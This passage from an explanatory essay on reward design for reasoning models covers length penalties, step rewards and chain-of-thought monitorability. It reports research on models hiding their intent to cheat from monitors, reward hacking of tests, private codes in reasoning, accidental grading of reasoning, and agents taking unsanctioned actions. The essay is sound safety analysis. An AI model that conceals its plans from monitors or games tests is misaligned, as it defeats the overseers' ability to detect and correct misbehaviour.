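| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

Training raised the model's score, as it was designed to, but the model lost a third of its accuracy. On a harder set of problems, the untrained model was right 15.3% of the time and used 97.3 tokens on average, which gives a score of −0.33, whereas an empty answer would score 0. Under this token penalty, writing nothing is the best response to a problem that the model rarely solves.

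Larger models can lose accuracy too. In *Length Value Model* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with a length penalty used 15% fewer tokens per answer on the AIME 2025 competition (5,599 instead of 6,595), but its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 51.3%. The paper's own method, which steers the original model towards shorter answers while it writes, reached 54.2% with about as many tokens as the penalised version. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference between the two methods is less than one problem. Still, a designer who wants shorter answers doesn't necessarily have to penalise length during training.

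A length penalty changes the best policy, so it fails the test for a training aid, but designers sometimes use it as one anyway. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model whose responses shrank to almost nothing under ordinary GRPO. The paper's method rewards substantive reasoning steps, but this made responses grow until training became unstable. A length penalty kept their length steady. Here the penalty offsets an incentive that another reward term created, so the designer should adjust the two together.

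It is more natural to treat brevity as part of the goal, because tokens cost money and users have to wait for them. The designer can then base λ on that expense and delay. If a correct answer is worth 10 cents and 1,000 tokens cost 1 cent, λ should be 0.0001, and 100 extra tokens only have to raise the probability of success by one percentage point to make up for their penalty. The penalty per token for the small model above was 50 times as large.

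This calculation leaves out the value of the reasoning for monitoring the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor, often another language model, to predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, models that reasoned for longer tended to be more monitorable. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could also nearly match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing cost a monitorability tax. A length penalty saves money partly by avoiding that tax, so a developer who relies on reading the reasoning should set λ lower than the token costs suggest.

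### Paying for correct steps

When a model solves a long problem, a reward for the final answer doesn't show which steps were right. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison between feedback on final answers and feedback on each step. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. For the step-level feedback, they used solutions written by people and asked people to mark the first major mistake in 1,560 of the model's solutions.

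They measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error is the share of solutions with a *correct* answer that contain at least one wrong step.

| Method | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, then a majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions, then a majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
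| Imitation, then a reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the last two rows, the reward model guided further training and also selected the answers. Feedback on steps made little difference to the final answers but greatly reduced reasoning errors.

The reward model trained on final answers did about as well as the one trained on steps. Its scores agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be peculiar to GSM8K. Their trace error rates are also noisy. The 3.4% in the table could be as low as 0%, counting only errors that both annotators marked, or as high as 6.8%, counting errors that either marked.

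OpenAI later found that a reward model trained on steps was much more reliable in mathematics, though its *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* says nobody knew how far this would apply to other subjects.

Depending on how the designer assigns it, a step reward can be only a training aid or it can change which policy is best. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each correct step earns 0.1. A three-step solution then earns 1.3, and the same solution padded out to ten correct steps earns 2, so the best policy is to write as many correct steps as possible.

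Potential-based shaping solves this problem. The designer can use as the potential an estimate of the probability that the solution will end correctly, and reward each step with the change in that estimate. If the estimate starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.7 and then 0.9, the first two steps receive 0.2 each. The potential is set to 0 at the end, so the last step receives −0.9. The total is −0.5, and it is the same for every solution to that question, however many steps the solution has. A reward model trained on final answers estimates this probability, so it could supply the potential if the designer keeps the model fixed.

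Newer step-level rewards don't all encourage padding. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) bases a reward for the reasoning process on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. With the GRPO algorithm, the reward shortened the responses of a 4-billion-parameter model by 8% but lengthened those of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by 22%. With another algorithm, GPG, it shortened both, by 17% and 3% respectively. The paper concludes that the reward is not a stand-in for length, which seems right because responses got shorter in three cases and longer in one.

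Correct steps can also be part of the goal. Uesato and colleagues give the example of education, where an answer without an understandable explanation may confuse a student. A teacher might well accept a few more wrong answers in exchange for explanations with fewer mistakes. Rewarding correct steps suits this teacher because the student uses the explanation itself.

The reward is less useful for checking dispositions, because it can show that each written step is valid but not that the model reached its answer by following those steps. Uesato and colleagues hope that understandable reasoning will eventually help reveal deceptive or unethical strategies, which would require the text to reflect what the model is actually doing.

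### Penalising stated intentions

A model that intends to cheat sometimes writes that it will, and the designer can easily penalise it for writing this. Such a penalty normally fits the oversight reading, except when a company shows the reasoning to customers and wants it to be presentable for its own sake. That company could show customers a separate summary instead.

The penalty falls to zero if the model stops intending to cheat, or if it still intends to cheat but no longer says so in its written reasoning. In a hypothetical programming task, honest work passes the tests 60% of the time, cheating always passes them, and the model receives a penalty of 0.5 whenever its reasoning states a plan to cheat.

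| Behaviour | Average task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats, and the reasoning reports it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cheats, and the reasoning doesn't report it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows have the same penalty, so they differ only in task reward, which is higher for cheating. Raising the penalty lowers the total reward only in the first row. Better tests would make honest work the best policy, even without a penalty on the text.

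Baker and colleagues found that directly optimising a model's reasoning may improve performance at first, but doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can cause the model to hide its intent (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, March 2025, as reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*).

The penalty can still work if the model needs to write its plan down to carry it out. If cheating without a written plan passed the tests only half the time, it would earn 0.5, less than the 0.6 for honest work. The penalty's effect depends on how much the model can do without written reasoning, so a penalty that improved one model's behaviour may only change what a more capable successor writes.

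A penalty that fails to stop cheating also removes evidence of it. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of tasks and states its plan to cheat in its written reasoning in 90% of those cases. If the reasoning contains no such plan, the probability that the model cheated is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.8), or 2.4%. If training then cuts the 90% to 5% without reducing the cheating, that probability rises to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.8), or 19%, which is almost the same as the 20% the designer would assume without reading the reasoning.

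### Reasoning graded by accident

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had unintentionally given graders access to their models' reasoning during training. A grader is the reward function or language model that scores each run. Neither company intended to penalise stated intentions, but a grader with access to the reasoning may give a lower score because of something in it.

Anthropic reported its error in a risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, about 8% of training episodes exposed the reasoning to the reward function, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, but mostly near the end of training. Graders also received the reasoning of an earlier model,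 Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

Redwood Research estimates that checking 100 random examples of what the reward function received would probably have revealed the largest error. The probability of missing an error that affects 8% of examples would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. However, a check of that size would reveal an error that affects 0.01% of examples less than 1% of the time. Redwood also suggests directly testing whether the reward depends on the reasoning, by changing only the reasoning in a sample of runs and seeing whether the reward changes. A team can automate this test.

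That post praised OpenAI for seemingly having avoided the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect such grading and found some in its past training runs. It published the results in May 2026 as *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the graders involved scored 1.5% of the runs, and GPT-5.4 Instant.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how OpenAI looked for damage:

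- It compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that didn't see it but had slightly different instructions.
- It tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
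- It graded reasoning on purpose in separate experiments. All but one of these involved more graded samples than any of the released models, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI examined did not change substantially.

OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused.

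The other 20% comes from effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. The reviewer imagines that the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and that the grader lowers the reward only in those runs. That would be about 15 runs per million (the review's figure is ten times too high). The model might learn to leave out such remarks while otherwise reasoning the same way, so the monitorability score wouldn't change. The reviewer thinks there is about a 3% chance that training suppressed something like this.

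A small proportion of a training run can still be a lot of training. If the reviewer's guess of ten trillion tokens for the whole run is right, a grader swayed by the reasoning 1% of the time would have affected up to 1.5 billion of them. Few published experiments on how quickly grading damages reasoning use that much training.

Even in the bad case, the reviewer expects the model's reasoning would still usually reveal a harmful action as the model took it. Developers would lose earlier evidence of worrying goals, before the model acted on them. I find this distinction useful for judging the disclosures, because OpenAI's tests are much stronger evidence about whether the reasoning still reveals harmful actions than about whether it still reveals worrying goals beforehand. The review also depends on some trust in OpenAI. The reviewer says the published evidence would not convince someone who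 assumed the company had reported it selectively.

### The case for leaving reasoning ungraded

Many researchers want developers to keep all such rewards away from the reasoning of their leading models. In 2025 OpenAI advised against strong direct pressure on this reasoning and recommended leaving it unrestricted for monitoring, which Mowshowitz endorses. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, more mildly recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, because it may be fragile. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also calls monitorability a fragile capability and asks developers to publish evaluations of it.

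OpenAI explains that when nobody grades a model's reasoning, training favours whatever reasoning helps the model reach a high-reward answer, and the model can write anything there without penalty. This reasoning is informative because its only function is to help the model reach that answer. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only actions and answers.

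*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) discusses a hacking incident in which OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions involving the company Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

A designer who leaves reasoning ungraded gives up a training signal that can improve performance in the short run. For stated intentions, this loss seems small, because the signal is least trustworthy when the outcome reward misses the cheating, which is when the designer needs it most.

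But the rule is harder to follow than it sounds. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into writing than OpenAI's do, and that accidental grading is not the main cause. He thinks the models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output, so rewards for the output also change the reasoning. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on any damage. Redwood therefore warns in its review against focusing too much on accidental grading, because these other influences may matter more.

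### When ungraded reasoning becomes less informative

An error in the outcome reward can by itself make reasoning uninformative. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three language models with rewards that depended only on the output. They trained one copy of each model with a reward that matched the instructions and another with a reward that favoured something else, such as exceeding a word limit, preferring one company's answers when judging, or writing programs that passed only some of the tests.

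The copies with the wrong reward followed it against the instructions 87% of the time on average, versus 5% for the others. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. Yan and Hewitt argue that this is because a model mainly reasons about what its prompt mentions, and the prompt never mentioned the real reward.

These rewards were unusually bad because they openly contradicted the instructions. Most faulty rewards in practice reinforce good work as well as some exploits. The experiment still shows that a developer can't assume reasoning is informative just because nobody graded it.

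As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt use another language model to guess what the reward favours from samples with high and low rewards, then add this description to the prompt during training. This raised monitorability by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method doesn't grade the reasoning either, and it doesn't require knowing the error in advance.

More capable models may also depend less on writing things down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied two indirect measures: how well a model performs without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning looks like. Models did better without written reasoning if they predicted text better before reinforcement learning or had certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training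 on model-generated data could increase models' control over how their reasoning looks. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

OpenAI's earlier findings were more hopeful. In December 2025, it found that monitorability did not materially decline over two large reinforcement learning runs. In March 2026, it reported that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning, and that more post-training reduced that control. The November result shows that some training has the opposite effect, so the amount of reinforcement learning alone does not reliably predict the effect.

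Recent models also fit the less hopeful picture. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company said direct pressure on the reasoning was not the cause. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models before release, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

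Even if there is less and less to protect, I don't think that is a reason for developers to grade the intentions a model states in its reasoning. In the programming example, the penalty worked only because the model couldn't cheat successfully without a written plan. As models get better at working without written reasoning, a penalty on it can do less to change their behaviour.

Competition makes restraint harder to sustain. Davies and Bearman point out that a developer may hesitate to make sacrifices for monitorability without some assurance that its rivals will too. They propose that developers regularly publish five indicators, including how faithfully the reasoning reflects the model's computation and how much harmful behaviour monitors miss. In their audit, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported all five, although each indicator had been reported by at least one of them.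 Publication alone may not be enough, since OpenAI released Astra while openly acknowledging its lower monitorability.

### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Some researchers accept grading if its purpose is to make reasoning more useful to monitors. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For reasoning c and output o, it is the average of

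ln π(o|c) − ln π(o),

where π(o|c) is the probability of the output after that reasoning, and π(o) is its probability averaged over all the reasoning the model might have written.

Suppose a model recommends the left and right corridors equally often. If its reasoning always determines which one it recommends, π(o|c) is 1 and π(o) is 0.5, so the mutual information between reasoning and recommendation is ln 2 = 0.693. If both recommendations remain equally likely after any reasoning, the mutual information is 0. The same reasoning followed by the same recommendation therefore scores 0.693 under the first model and 0 under the second. Unlike a penalty on forbidden statements, the mutual-information term depends on the policy.

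The method needs neither a monitor nor labelled examples of bad reasoning, so developers can keep their monitors out of training and use them as an independent check. Bakker and Anwar tested it on models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through compression, training against a monitor, or training on invented documents. The method improved monitorability in all three cases. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning was undamaged.

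The formula has two weaknesses. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the output, so a model that always gives the same correct answer to a question scores 0 on it. If the designer computes the term question by question, it may reward unnecessary variety, much as an entropy bonus does. The score also doesn't depend on what the words mean, so a private code that determined the answer would score as highly as plain English. The improvement in Bakker and Anwar's tests suggests that their models kept to language that monitors could use, but they might not do so with longer training. A KL penalty towards a model that reasons in plain English would discourage a private code.
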